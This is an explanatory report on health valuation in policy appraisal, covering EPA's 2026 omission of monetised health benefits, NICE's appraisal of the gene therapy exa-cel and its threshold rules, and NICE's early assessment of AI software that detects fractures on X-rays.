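The next step is to estimate how many people fall ill or die at a given exposure. For fine particles, two large studies of American adults give values that differ by a factor of two. For ozone, the estimate based on long-term exposure is about eight times the one based on short-term exposure. The choice between the two ozone estimates accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap between $27 million and $92 million.

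EPA valued each prevented death at $12.8 million, an average from 26 studies published between 1974 and 1991. Preventing deaths accounts for 98% of the dollar benefits of reducing fine particles and 95% of those of reducing ozone, so an error in this value would change the total benefits by almost the same percentage.

These errors multiply. If each of the four steps could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and all the errors were in the same direction, the result would be about five times too high or too low. If the errors were independent, some would cancel, and an overall error of a factor of 2.25 would be roughly as likely as an error of 1.5 at a single step. A range built only from worst cases therefore overstates the uncertainty, and a probability distribution corrects for this.

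### A range, a distribution and a missing number

The 2024 figures show how much the form of reporting matters:

| How EPA reports health effects | Yearly net total for the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|
| Two estimates | Loss of $8 million or gain of $46 million |
| Probabilities, if both estimates were equally likely | Average gain of $19 million, with a 50% chance of a loss |
| No dollar value | Loss of $22.6 million |

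With two estimates, a reader can see that the proposal's costs might exceed its benefits. Probabilities would make the estimates more informative, although EPA had no good basis for choosing them. An official could still calculate a switching value, the probability of the larger estimate at which the average changes from a loss to a gain. If one of the two estimates is right, that probability is about 15%. The total without health effects is worse than either of the estimates that EPA later judged too uncertain to publish, even though it looks the most definite of the three.

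Putting a dollar value on the health effects might not have changed the conclusion about the final rule. Applying the 2024 values per ton to the projected emissions, including ammonia, gives a range from a health gain of about $23 million to a health loss of about $48 million by 2032. The rule would still show a net gain over the old standard at a 3% discount rate, but at 7%, one combination of assumptions produces a net loss of about $12 million. Even this comparison is biased in the rule's favor, because it counts thirty years of fuel savings but counts pollution only through 2032.

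The omission matters more for the choice between the final rule and the stricter proposal, because without a dollar value for the health benefits, the proposal just looks more expensive.

### EPA's reasons

EPA's main argument was that its earlier practice had given the public more confidence in the dollar figures than the science could support, especially now that the air is cleaner and the remaining effects are harder to measure. It objected to publishing single figures where a range, or the emissions alone, would have been more honest. It particularly criticized dollar values per ton, which treat every ton as equally harmful wherever a plant releases it.

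EPA also questioned whether to count health gains in places where the air already meets national standards. It pointed out that most of the benefits of many air rules, including rules aimed at other pollutants, had come from reducing fine particles and ozone. Since regulations can have large effects on the economy, EPA wanted to be confident in a benefit before using it. It said it would keep reporting emissions in tons and return to dollar values once its models were good enough. Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* reports that the agency gave no date for this. A spokesperson told Axios that declining to put a dollar value on health was not the same as ignoring it, and the 2026 analysis does describe asthma, hospital admissions and early deaths in words.

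The criticism of values per ton is fair, at least for this rule, because EPA had taken the values from another industry and the method performs worst for nitrogen oxides. But the agency had clearly disclosed these weaknesses in 2024, when it published two estimates and recalculated them with values from other industries.

### The replies

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) answered EPA point by point in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, written for the think tank Resources for the Future. Hubbell led the EPA team that developed the agency's software for estimating these benefits, so he is partly defending his own work.

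They reply first that EPA has reported uncertainty for decades. Its software calculates probabilities for the number of deaths and their dollar value, and scientific panels have repeatedly reviewed the methods. This defence applies better to EPA's largest rules than to the turbine proposal, for which the agency gave two estimates and no probabilities. They also note that Circular A-4 and EPA's guidelines call for a single best estimate alongside a range. If the range was missing, EPA could have added it and kept the estimate.

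They cite hundreds of studies on valuing deaths, including 277 from 49 countries in a 2025 OECD review. These studies are good evidence that analysts can produce a reasonable figure, but weaker evidence for the $12.8 million that EPA used, which comes from much older research.

Hubbell and Krupnick argue that a national air quality standard reflects a policy judgement about an adequate margin of safety. Expert panels have found no level below which fine particles become harmless, although Hubbell and Krupnick accept that the evidence is less certain at low concentrations. EPA used to handle this uncertainty by showing how much of the benefit came from reducing concentrations above the standard and how much from reducing those below it, so sceptical readers could discount the part they doubted.

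They also reject the idea that benefits from reducing other pollutants shouldn't count, which conflicts with Circular A-4's rule on side effects. As an example of a side benefit, they cite the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, which the United States introduced in 1974 to save fuel and which also reduced road deaths. Objecting to such benefits is also odd in a turbine rule, because EPA's own account of the harm from nitrogen oxides is mostly about ozone and fine particles.

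In *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, Lisa Robinson, who studies benefit-cost analysis at Harvard, agrees with OMB that an omitted benefit ends up counting as zero. She adds that officials can learn almost nothing about health from tons of emissions alone. Even a range as wide as $500 million to $1 billion would help them more than no figure. She expects the supposedly temporary policy to last, because EPA has lost many of the staff and much of the money it would need to improve its models.

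Her main example is the 2024 national standard for fine particles, often called the soot standard. EPA expected it to cost about $590 million in 2032 and bring benefits of more than $22 billion. The benefit estimate would have to be about 37 times too high for the costs to exceed the benefits, so even a rough estimate is enough to show which is larger. The turbine proposal was much closer to breaking even, so a falsely precise figure could have misled people.

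Some observers doubt that this will change EPA's decisions. Jeff Holmstead, who ran air policy at EPA under George W. Bush, told Axios that the agency had recently used benefit figures mostly to win support for its rules. Hubbell replied that they also help EPA choose its broader direction. Both could be right, but even if Holmstead is, the public has lost a figure it could use to argue with the agency.

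### The practice since January

EPA appears to have kept to the policy. Its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), published in October, covers a plan to relax pollution standards for oil and gas wells. The summary gives the economic gain to producers and consumers in dollars and lists the extra emissions in a separate table. EPA did simulate how those emissions would change ozone levels, which is one step closer to a health estimate than it got with turbines.

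Six environmental and health groups challenged the turbine rule in a federal appeals court in Washington in March. In *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life*, NRDC complains that EPA counted what controls would cost industry but not what cleaner air would save by preventing deaths and hospital visits. The oil and gas industry brought its own challenge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026). The court appears not to have ruled by early December. In June, the same court upheld the soot standard, which challengers had argued EPA lacked the power to issue, according to King's *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule* (2026).

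### Checking estimates afterwards

The best test of false precision is to compare old estimates with what happened, which is easier for costs than for benefits. A power company has invoices for its catalyst, but nobody can identify a person who is alive because a turbine emitted less. To measure a rule's benefits, researchers must estimate how dirty the air would have been without it and how many people would have died, which means repeating much of the original modelling.

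The link between pollution and health is easier to test. Hubbell and Krupnick cite two studies that found gains in US life expectancy as fine particles declined. These studies support the step in EPA's calculation that estimates how health responds to pollution, but they don't show whether EPA's estimate for any particular rule was accurate.

Cost estimates tend to be too high because analysts cannot foresee inventions or the cheapest way companies will find to comply. EPA acknowledged in both turbine analyses that it might have overestimated costs for this reason, and in 2024 it added that it might have underestimated them if the controls worked less well than expected.

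Outside researchers have also recalculated the effects of EPA's larger repeals and reached very different results from the agency's. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) reports that correcting EPA's assumptions and accounting errors turns a projected net benefit into a net loss of $670 billion. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the harm from dirtier air at about $780 billion, including the effect of EPA's repeal of power-plant standards. These recalculations can expose bad assumptions, but they compare one forecast with another, and the real outcomes will take years to appear.

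### The same test for costs and benefits

EPA's own cost figures would not have met its demand for confidence. To calculate the savings, EPA assumed that companies would build two to four efficient turbines every five years, run them at 15% of capacity for thirty years and pay $3.43 per million British thermal units of gas. It priced the controls on industrial turbines as if owners would install catalysts, though it expected many to comply by cheaper means. At a 7% discount rate, the resulting saving ranges from $1.0 million to $4.6 million a year, which is proportionally wider than the range from $27 million to $92 million.

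EPA published the saving anyway, with a single paragraph on the uncertainty of its costs. An EPA (2026) fact sheet calls the results the rule's "net benefits". Carrie Jenks of Harvard told Axios that pricing only the costs wrongly implies that they are the more precise figures.

Whoever prepares an appraisal, whether a person or an AI adviser, should therefore decide how much uncertainty is acceptable before seeing the results, and apply that standard to both costs and benefits. If an AI adviser gives a monetary value to the income from the £10 hospital charge but only describes the patients who would stop booking, its total will be biased towards the charge only because money is easier to count.

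An agency that distrusts its health model can still run a break-even analysis. Dividing the 2024 proposal's costs by the tons of nitrogen oxides it would avoid, with both discounted at 2%, gives a break-even value of about $21,000 per ton. EPA's two estimates of the value per ton, after accounting for side effects, were about $14,000 and $65,000.

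## How NICE appraises a treatment: the gene therapy exa-cel

NICE works out what a treatment costs for each extra QALY, rather than putting a price on each death or illness as the EPA used to. It then asks whether the NHS could gain more health by spending the money on other patients. Exa-cel, a gene therapy for an inherited blood disorder, was a hard test of this method because its manufacturer, a team of outside academics and NICE's committee disagreed about many of the most important numbers.

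People with transfusion-dependent beta-thalassaemia cannot make enough healthy red blood cells. NICE's *Committee discussion*, the published account of the committee's reasoning, explains that they need transfusions, each of which can take eight hours, every few weeks for life. Iron from the transfused blood damages the heart and liver, and the drugs that remove it are toxic. A stem cell transplant can cure the disease, but UK hospitals carried out only 12 for thalassaemia in 2021, and many patients have no matching donor.

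To make exa-cel, Vertex Pharmaceuticals edits a gene in a patient's own stem cells so that they produce the form of haemoglobin that babies have before birth. A hospital then returns the cells to the patient in a single infusion. Fierce Pharma's *England's NICE clears Vertex, CRISPR's Casgevy in beta thalassemia* reports a list price of £1,651,000 and estimates that up to 460 people are eligible. Treating all of them would cost about £760 million before a confidential discount.

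### Whose health and whose costs

NICE starts by writing a scope, which companies, patient groups and clinicians can comment on. For exa-cel, the scope covered patients with no matched related donor. The baseline for comparison, which NICE calls the comparator, was existing care: transfusions and iron removal.

The scope also told Vertex to follow the "reference case", a standard method that keeps appraisals of different treatments comparable. A company may add other analyses if it labels and justifies them. NICE (2022) sets out the reference case in a manual that it last revised in March 2026:

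| | In the main result | Outside the main result |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Patients, and carers where the company shows a substantial effect | Benefits other than health, which the committee may discuss |
| Costs | The NHS and publicly funded social care | Lost work, patients' own expenses, other public services |
| Time | Long enough to show every important difference, often a lifetime | |
| Discount rate | 3.5% for both costs and health | 1.5% for some lasting cures |
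| Weight of a QALY | Equal for everyone, except in severe conditions | Other weights in exceptional cases, but not by social group |

NICE leaves out lost work because its task is to help the NHS use a fixed budget well, and a patient's wages do not pay for anyone else's care. Counting wages would also favour treatments for people in paid jobs over treatments for pensioners. But the rule excludes a large part of this disease's burden. One patient told the committee that an employer would not accept five or six absences a month for appointments. In its submission, included in NICE's committee papers, *Exagamglogene autotemcel for treating transfusion-dependent beta-thalassaemia* (2024), Vertex assumed that patients on transfusions miss 20% of their working time. It found that including such "societal benefits" would lower the cost per QALY, but the public version of the submission omits the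 figure.

NICE does not count a parent's lost wages, but it can count lost health if the company provides evidence that the disease harms carers and that the treatment would help them. Vertex noted that it had left the burden on parents out of its main result. When relatives provide care that the NHS might otherwise have to provide, the committee can also consider the cost of their time, in separate figures.

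Some effects on the NHS itself are also missing. Vertex's model included the price of each unit of blood that exa-cel saves, but not the benefit to other patients of easing blood shortages.

### Cost per QALY and net health benefit

NICE's main measure is a ratio, which economists call the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio:

cost per QALY gained = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs

A treatment that costs £60,000 more than existing care and brings 2 more QALYs costs £30,000 per QALY. NICE judges whether that is good value by comparing it with a threshold, which represents what the NHS would otherwise pay to gain a QALY. The threshold is now £25,000 to £35,000, but it was £20,000 to £30,000 when the committee considered exa-cel.

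Net health benefit uses the same figures to show how much health the NHS as a whole gains or loses:

net health benefit = extra QALYs − (extra cost ÷ threshold)

At a threshold of £25,000 per QALY, the £60,000 would have bought other patients 2.4 QALYs, so paying for the treatment causes a net loss of 0.4 QALYs. At £35,000 per QALY, it would have bought them 1.71, so paying for the treatment produces a net gain of about 0.29.

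Net health benefit is also harder to misread than the ratio. Suppose a cheaper treatment saves £60,000 but patients lose 2 QALYs. Its ratio is also £30,000 per QALY, but this time the NHS gains 0.4 QALYs at the £25,000 threshold, because the savings buy more health than the patients lose.

The committee uses judgement in applying the threshold. It normally approves a treatment whose cost per QALY is below the range. As that cost rises, it needs better reasons to approve the treatment, such as strong evidence or benefits not counted in the QALYs. For severe conditions, it multiplies the QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7.

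Vertex asked for the 1.2 multiplier. NICE measures severity by how many QALYs patients can expect to lose compared with other people of the same age. The multiplier starts at a loss of either 12 QALYs or 85% of the QALYs they would otherwise expect. At the required discount rate of 3.5%, Vertex's own model gave a loss of 9.51 QALYs, which is 42%. Vertex had qualified only by discounting at 1.5%, which the committee did not allow. The company objected that the test discriminates against diseases that get worse slowly. Discounting does have that effect, because for a patient aged 21, a year of full health at 55 counts as 0.31 of a year at 3.5%. The committee replied that using both the number of QALYs and the percentage already covers more than the immediate risk of death.

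### The company's model and the academics' critique

The main evidence came from a trial without a comparison group. Of the 42 patients followed for at least 16 months, 39 had gone a year without a transfusion, when they would otherwise have needed about 16. Vertex had to project this result over patients' whole lifetimes.

To do so, it built a Markov model, which moves an imaginary group of patients between four states: needing transfusions, needing fewer, needing none, and death. A patient's state determined their iron level, which determined their risk of complications such as heart disease and diabetes. These complications affected costs and quality of life.

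Academics at the University of York checked this work for NICE and judged Vertex's model unsuitable for making a decision. It was a Markov model that did not track individual patients, and it kept the mix of iron levels constant even though people with the most iron should die soonest, which would lower the average level among survivors.

York's version of the model left out complications. The academics admitted that this biased the result against exa-cel, but argued that the committee could allow for the bias because it knew the direction. This argument is incomplete, because a committee comparing a result with a threshold also needs to know how large the bias is. The committee chose Vertex's structure because complications are central to the disease, and told the company to submit a better model next time.

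The two sides also disagreed about the numbers in the model:

| | Vertex | York | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 1.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Source for quality of life | Interviews | Trial questionnaire | Interviews |
| Transfusions a year without exa-cel | 16.4 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| Patients who relapse | None | None, with 2.19% and 10% as tests | None |
| People who drop out before the infusion | Not fully counted | Counted | Counted |

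NICE's *Exagamglogene autotemcel for treating transfusion-dependent beta-thalassaemia* (2024), slides for the committee's meeting, rates three disputes as having a large effect on the result: the structure of the model, the discount rate and quality of life.

NICE prefers to measure quality of life with a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D, on which 1 means full health. Patients in the trial scored 0.89 on average before treatment. York pointed out that people of the same age and sex score 0.94, which would leave exa-cel little to improve. Patients and doctors told the committee that people who have never known life without the disease tend to rate their health highly, and that some feel cultural pressure not to seem weak.

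Vertex instead used a study that asked members of the public how many years of life they would give up to avoid the condition. Its values were 0.73 for people on transfusions and 0.93 for people who no longer need them. York suspected that the interview descriptions were loaded. The committee thought York's values understated the burden of transfusions, so it used the interview values but asked for more questionnaire data. Both sources are probably inaccurate, because patients may have adapted to their illness and the public has to imagine it.

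NICE allows the lower discount rate only if patients would otherwise die or live with severe impairment, if the treatment is likely to restore them to full or nearly full health, and if the benefits are likely to last a very long time. The committee accepted that the disease was severe enough. But it was unsure whether exa-cel would reverse existing organ damage, or how long the effect would last, so it kept the rate at 3.5%.

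A rough calculation shows how much these two choices matter. Suppose exa-cel improves quality of life by the same amount every year for fifty years, and ignore any extra years of life:

| Yearly improvement | QALYs at 3.5% | QALYs at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, from the interviews | 4.69 | 7.00 |
| 0.05, from the questionnaire, if patients reach the average for their age | 1.17 | 1.75 |

The largest figure is six times the smallest, although the treatment works equally well in all four cases.

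### What a thousand simulations left out

NICE expects companies to test their models with the kind of Monte Carlo simulation that Circular A-4 describes, which health economists call probabilistic sensitivity analysis. Each run gives a new estimate of the costs and QALYs.

Suppose the £60,000 treatment brings 1 QALY in half the runs and 3 QALYs in the other half. At a £35,000 threshold, the NHS loses 0.71 QALYs in the first case and gains 1.29 in the second. The average is a gain of 0.29 QALYs, but there is a 50% chance that approval is a mistake. NICE asks companies for both the average and the probability of a mistake.

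Vertex ran its model 1,000 times and compared the average cost per QALY with its original estimate. The two were evidently close, because the company wrote that the comparison showed "low uncertainty and high confidence in the results of the model". But a close match doesn't show that uncertainty is low, since widely scattered results can have the same average as similar ones.

The ranges that Vertex chose were also too narrow to include the values in dispute:

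| Input | 95% range in Vertex's simulation | Competing value |
|---|---|---|
| Transfusions a year | 14.9 to 18.0 | 13.7 (York) |
| Quality of life on transfusions | 0.69 to 0.75 | 0.89 (trial questionnaire) |
| Death rate on transfusions, compared with the general population | 2.8 to 4.1 times | 2.5 times (York) |

The simulation therefore tested how far the result would move if Vertex was roughly right about everything, but not whether Vertex had chosen the right study or model structure. In its manual, NICE asks companies to examine such choices in separate scenarios. Vertex ran some, but the probabilities it reported did not account for them. An AI adviser could make the same mistake even if it produced a thousand runs in seconds.

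### Counting who gains

Most people with beta-thalassaemia in the UK have Pakistani, Indian or Bangladeshi backgrounds, and many live in deprived areas. Vertex used a method called distributional cost-effectiveness analysis to argue that exa-cel was therefore worth more than its QALYs indicated. The method estimates which social groups gain health from a treatment and which lose health because the NHS has less to spend on other care.

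Take a treatment that brings 100 QALYs and displaces care worth 110, with the losses shared equally across the population:

| Fifth of the population | QALYs gained | QALYs lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived | 40 | 22 | +18 |
| Second | 25 | 22 | +3 |
| Third | 15 | 22 | −7 |
| Fourth | 12 | 22 | −10 |
| Least deprived | 8 | 22 | −14 |
| Total | 100 | 110 | −10 |

The treatment reduces total health by 10 QALYs but narrows the gap between rich and poor. Some analysts stop there and let the committee decide. Others apply weights, usually with a formula that resembles the income weights in Circular A-4:

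weight = (group's expected lifetime health ÷ that of the least deprived group)^−a

The exponent a measures how much total health the public would give up for a more equal distribution. Vertex used 11, from a 2017 study, and gave the five groups weights of 6.67, 3.13, 2.17, 1.33 and 1. York preferred 3.5, from a 2024 study. If Vertex's weights came from this formula, an exponent of 3.5 would cut the largest weight from 6.67 to about 1.8. In the example, the loss of 10 QALYs becomes a weighted gain of about 3 with York's exponent and about 87 with Vertex's.

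Vertex presented its weighted result as a "co-base case", with the same standing as the unweighted one. NICE's staff told the committee that the manual did not allow such weights and that the evidence for them was not strong enough. The committee looked at the unweighted analysis instead. It concluded that exa-cel would probably reduce health inequalities, and agreed to accept weaker evidence and a higher cost per QALY than it otherwise would have.

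The committee did not publish how much higher a cost per QALY it would accept. If a committee accepts £36,000 per QALY when its normal limit is £30,000, it has in effect multiplied the QALYs by 1.2. So this committee did apply a weight, but nobody outside it can see that weight or compare it with another committee's. It had good reason not to adopt a formula, since published exponents range from 3.5 to 11, but it could still have published the figure it settled on.

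Sorting people by deprivation also did not show that patients from ethnic minorities find it much harder to get a matched donor, at any income, so the committee had to consider this separately. York added that exa-cel might even widen inequalities, because such an expensive treatment takes money from other care. In the example, if the most deprived fifth lost 40 QALYs of other care instead of 22, its gain would disappear.

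### Approval on condition of further data

The committee met on 14 February 2024. It discussed the disease, the trial and the model in public, then went through the confidential figures in private with Vertex, York, NHS England and the experts. Only committee members stayed for the decision.

Although the committee had agreed with Vertex on the model's structure, quality of life and the number of transfusions, exa-cel still cost more per QALY than the committee could accept, so it refused routine funding. It then considered a pessimistic case, with relapses and York's figures, which was also too expensive, and an optimistic case, with the 1.5% discount rate, in which the cost per QALY fell below the acceptable range.

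That was enough for "managed access", under which the NHS pays for a medicine from a separate fund while the company collects more data. The current manual limits this to five years. Vertex will follow the trial's patients for longer and use data from a European transplant registry. The committee expected the new data to show how long the effect lasts and how many people drop out before the infusion. It expected to learn less about patients who stay on transfusions, and doubted that the data would resolve the uncertainty about life expectancy.

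Managed access suits a medicine taken every month, because if the NHS stops offering it to new patients, it has paid only for the doses already used. With exa-cel, the NHS commits the whole cost of a patient's treatment at once. Disappointing data can change the decision only for patients who have not yet had the infusion. Because at most 460 people are eligible, there may not be many left.

NICE issued its final draft guidance in August 2024. According to NICE's *Equality impact assessment* (2024), there was no earlier draft, so the public had no version to comment on. Companies and patient groups taking part in an appraisal can appeal against the final draft or the process behind it. NICE published the finished guidance on 11 September, so soon afterwards that it seems unlikely anyone appealed. NICE later approved exa-cel for severe sickle cell disease on similar terms, reversing a draft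 refusal from March 2024, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *NICE recommends gene therapy for severe sickle cell disease*.

Outsiders can read an unusual amount of the argument, including Vertex's submission, York's critique and the statements of patients and doctors. They can see, for example, that Vertex assumed a unit of blood costs £238. But NICE removed the total costs, the QALYs and every cost per QALY, because these figures would reveal the discounted price.

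The published figures show roughly how much the price matters. If 9.51 QALYs are 42% of what a healthy person of the same age could expect, that person could expect about 22.6. At the list price, and before any savings on other care, exa-cel would have to add 55 QALYs, more than twice that, to cost £30,000 per QALY. The savings and the confidential discount must therefore have lowered the net cost a great deal for even the optimistic case to be acceptable.

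### What better evidence is worth

NICE's manual tells the committee to consider the likelihood of a wrong decision and its consequences. Economists combine the two in a single figure, the expected value of perfect information, which is the most anyone should pay to remove all uncertainty before deciding.

Suppose a treatment has a 60% chance of bringing a net gain of £10 million, with health valued at the threshold, and a 40% chance of a net loss of £8 million. Approving it now brings an average gain of £2.8 million:

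0.6 × £10 million − 0.4 × £8 million = £2.8 million

If the committee could find out beforehand whether the treatment brings a gain, it would approve it only when it does, for an average gain of £6 million. Perfect information is therefore worth £3.2 million, and a study that costs more than that is not worth doing.

Information can be worth even more when a treatment looks like a bad buy. If the chances are reversed, with 40% for the gain and 60% for the loss, approval loses £0.8 million on average and the committee should refuse it. But finding out first which outcome is true would bring an average of £4 million, because there is a 40% chance that refusal is a mistake. This is the economic argument for managed access, although under managed access the NHS pays for the treatment while it waits for the evidence.

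A real study is worth less than these figures, because it removes only some of the uncertainty and takes time. Repeating the calculation for one input at a time helps to decide what to study first. The committee listed seven uncertainties about exa-cel but did not say what resolving each would be worth. Hospital records could probably settle the number of transfusions cheaply. Life expectancy may matter more, but measuring it would take decades.

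### New rules for evidence on inequality

Exa-cel was one of the cases that led NICE to write rules for distributional analysis, which it added to its manual in May 2025. A company may now submit such an analysis as supporting evidence if there is clear evidence that eligible patients bear a significant burden of health inequality. The analysis must not weight QALYs by social group. If the effect on inequality is substantial, the committee can accept a higher cost per QALY, but it must consider the care other patients would lose and explain its reasons.

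NICE's *Support document* on health inequalities states that companies should normally group people by the deprivation of their area and assume that every group is equally likely to take up the treatment. They should also assume that losses from displaced care fall equally on every group, as in the example above, and test other patterns separately.

The new rules largely turn the exa-cel committee's approach into policy, and the approach remains vague. pharmaphorum's *NICE's health inequalities modular update* points out that NICE has not defined a "substantial" effect or said how far the threshold can move. The University of York, where researchers developed the method, expects the change to make a "modest but real difference" to funding decisions.

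NICE's health inequalities update has made very little difference so far. *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026), a staff report to NICE's board in July 2026, covers the first year. It lists only two medicines for which a company had submitted a health inequalities analysis and a committee had published its view, with a third in progress. For pembrolizumab, a treatment for cervical cancer, the committee criticised the analysis but accepted that the drug could reduce inequalities and that this could affect the acceptable cost. For zanidatamab, a treatment for biliary tract cancer, it found a negligible effect on inequalities.

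NICE says it expected low numbers, because the rules are for exceptional cases and companies need time to gather the data. That is plausible after one year. However, companies submit the evidence voluntarily, and they have no reason to submit an analysis showing that their product would widen the gap. Committees will therefore mostly see distributional analyses of treatments that help deprived groups, and will appraise treatments that mainly benefit better-off patients without one.

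### A higher threshold, and ministers' power to set it

In April 2026, NICE's threshold rose from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. The government also decided to let ministers set it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) gives the government's reasons and summarises 203 consultation responses.

The government argues that the threshold determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments, and that elected politicians should make that choice. The power covers only the threshold, and NICE keeps control of its other methods, such as the discount rate. NICE no longer has to consult on changes to its methods that follow from a minister's direction. The government said that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a decision that was not its own, though NICE may still consult on how to carry out the decision.

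Many respondents feared political interference and a loss of NICE's independence. Of the 203, 155 opposed ending the duty to consult. Businesses were much more supportive of the power itself, and 89% of them wanted it to cover all NICE guidance on health spending. Some respondents asked for ministers to control the discount rate too, which shows how the power could grow.

The government can reasonably argue that how much to spend on health is a political question, but the threshold is also meant to reflect a fact, which is how much health other patients lose when the NHS pays for something new. NICE's manual says that the right maximum is the cost of a QALY in the care that a new treatment displaces, and that NICE lacks the data to calculate it precisely. Ministers can change the threshold without changing that cost. If the NHS gets a QALY for every £25,000 it spends on existing care, other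 patients lose 1.4 QALYs for each one it buys at £35,000, unless the government also increases the budget.

A higher threshold also makes net health benefit harder to interpret. According to the manual, a positive figure means the treatment improves the population's health overall, but this is true only if the threshold reflects what the NHS gives up to fund the treatment. If a minister raises the threshold to attract drug companies, a treatment can show a positive net health benefit and leave the population in worse health. Several respondents asked the government to publish an impact assessment whenever it changes the threshold.

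## AI tools that advise clinicians: fracture detection in England and a language model in Kenya

NICE appraises software as well as medicines. In January 2025 it let the NHS use four AI products that mark possible fractures on X-rays, provided that their makers collected better evidence. Researchers in Nairobi have tested AI Consult, which uses a large language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) to check clinicians' notes on almost any illness. There is fairly good evidence that clinicians make fewer mistakes with both kinds of tool, but much weaker evidence that patients end up healthier.

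### Finding fractures

In an English emergency department, a nurse or doctor usually reads an X-ray first. A specialist checks it later, sometimes days or weeks after the patient has gone home. Clinicians miss fractures or diagnose them late in about 3% to 10% of cases, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025). AI software helps the nurse or doctor but cannot replace them, because UK radiation rules require a trained person to interpret every X-ray.

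NICE considered five products and 16 studies. The slides for its committee, NICE's *Artificial intelligence software to help detect fractures* (2024), give these results from a key study of each of four products:

| Product | Readers | Fractures found, without and with AI | Healthy people correctly cleared, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoneView | Emergency physicians | 61% and 74% | 91% and 97% |
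| RBfracture | Emergency trainees | 74% and 83% | 87% and 90% |
| Rayvolve | Emergency physicians | 79% and 94% | 85% and 85% |
| TechCare Alert | Junior radiologists | 92% and 95% | 97% and 98% |

Sensitivity is the share of fractures found, and specificity is the share of people without fractures who are correctly cleared. NICE found no study that compared clinicians with and without the fifth product, qMSK, so it restricted qMSK to research.

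The apparently large gains are measured against a doubtful baseline. Across the studies, readers without AI missed a median of 28% of fractures, but clinical experts told the committee that clinicians do better than this in practice. Readers in the studies usually saw an X-ray on its own, whereas a nurse in an emergency department can press on a sore wrist and ask how the patient fell. If clinicians miss fewer fractures in practice, the software has less to add. None of the studies took place in the UK. In at least three of them, the researchers used the software's output to help decide which X-rays showed a fracture, which favours the software.

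### Where the savings came from

The Peninsula Technology Assessment Group (PenTAG), which assessed the evidence for NICE, built a simple economic model. It sorts patients into four groups, according to whether they have a fracture and whether the reader reports one, and gives each group a cost and a number of QALYs. For suspected hip fractures, the figures per 1,000 patients work out like this:

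| Result | Cost per patient | Patients without AI | Patients with BoneView |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture found | £57,471 | 161 | 197 |
| Fracture missed | £57,961 | 56 | 20 |
| False alarm | £57,471 | 102 | 70 |
| Correctly cleared | £0 | 681 | 713 |

BoneView saves about £1,600 per patient in this model. Nearly all of the saving comes from the 32 fewer false alarms, because PenTAG assumed that every false alarm leads to an unnecessary hip operation. The committee heard that this was highly unlikely, since doctors who are unsure would order a CT or MRI scan first. If a false alarm led to a £200 scan instead, the saving would fall to about £24 per patient, before subtracting the cost of the software.

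That assumption also affects the overall result, because hips supplied almost all of BoneView's net health benefit across the three fracture sites in the model. The total benefit was 0.032 QALYs per patient, with a 95% range from a loss of 0.003 to a gain of 0.072. PenTAG calculated that BoneView would be worth buying at up to £632 per scan, against an assumed price of £1. The committee also noted that a £50,000 set-up cost barely changed the results. Spread over five years at the model's 1,334 scans a year, that cost adds £7.50 per scan, which is trivial compared with £1,600 but not with £24.

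Another error biased the model against the software. PenTAG assumed that a patient with a missed fracture is in pain for two to four weeks, then comes back and gets the usual treatment. But a wrist can start to heal in the wrong position and need a different operation. The committee therefore thought the model undervalued finding fractures, though it had no data to show by how much.

PenTAG also compared radiology residents in France who used BoneView with unassisted emergency trainees from a different study. Some of the software's apparent benefit may therefore come from the residents' training in radiology.

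### Approval on plausible grounds

The committee could still approve the products because an early assessment requires less evidence than a full one. Under NICE's manual for health technology (NICE, 2025), a committee needs enough evidence that a product brings benefits and is good value to recommend it for routine use, but only "plausible potential" for both, and risks that hospitals can manage, to recommend it for early use. The assessors may review the literature quickly and use a rough model with larger assumptions, as long as they state those assumptions clearly.

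The arrangement resembles managed access for exa-cel, but a mistake has less serious consequences. A hospital can stop using fracture software when its contract ends, and a specialist still checks each X-ray later. NICE tells committees to demand more confidence when a product involves large costs that the NHS cannot recover. Hospitals pay for the software from their ordinary budgets, and the companies must arrange funding for the research.

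NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures* (2025) lists two essential gaps in the evidence. The companies have two years, until January 2027, to fill them, and the committee will not recommend routine use unless they do. The first gap is accuracy among the staff who would use the software in the NHS. The second is the effect on patients and services, including further injuries, recalls to hospital and referrals to fracture clinics. NICE suggests comparing hospitals before and after they introduce the software, ideally alongside a hospital that has not introduced it, to show what would have changed anyway.

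NICE treats evidence on ethnicity, income and bone disease as useful but not essential. It warns that the software may be less accurate for people from ethnic minorities or with low incomes, and tells clinicians to take this into account. A clinician can hardly do that without knowing how much less accurate it might be. The software could also narrow gaps between hospitals by helping small units with less experienced staff.

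There is no final result yet. NICE has since renumbered the guidance, but its recommendations were unchanged in June 2026. Five NHS studies of RBfracture should have finished by the end of 2025, and a study of BoneView in children was due to finish in August 2026, but NICE does not appear to have published a new assessment.

### The July 2025 change

NICE ran the fracture assessment as part of a pilot. In July 2025 it made early assessment a standard route and merged three separate programmes, for diagnostic tests, medical devices and procedures such as keyhole surgery, into one. Under the new manual, NICE chooses one of three types of assessment:

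| Type | Typical product | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Early use | New to the NHS, with little evidence | Is it promising enough to use while the company collects data? |
| Routine use | Better evidence, but not yet standard care | Does it bring enough health for its cost? |
| Existing use | Already common, with several similar versions on sale | Do the differences between versions justify their prices? |

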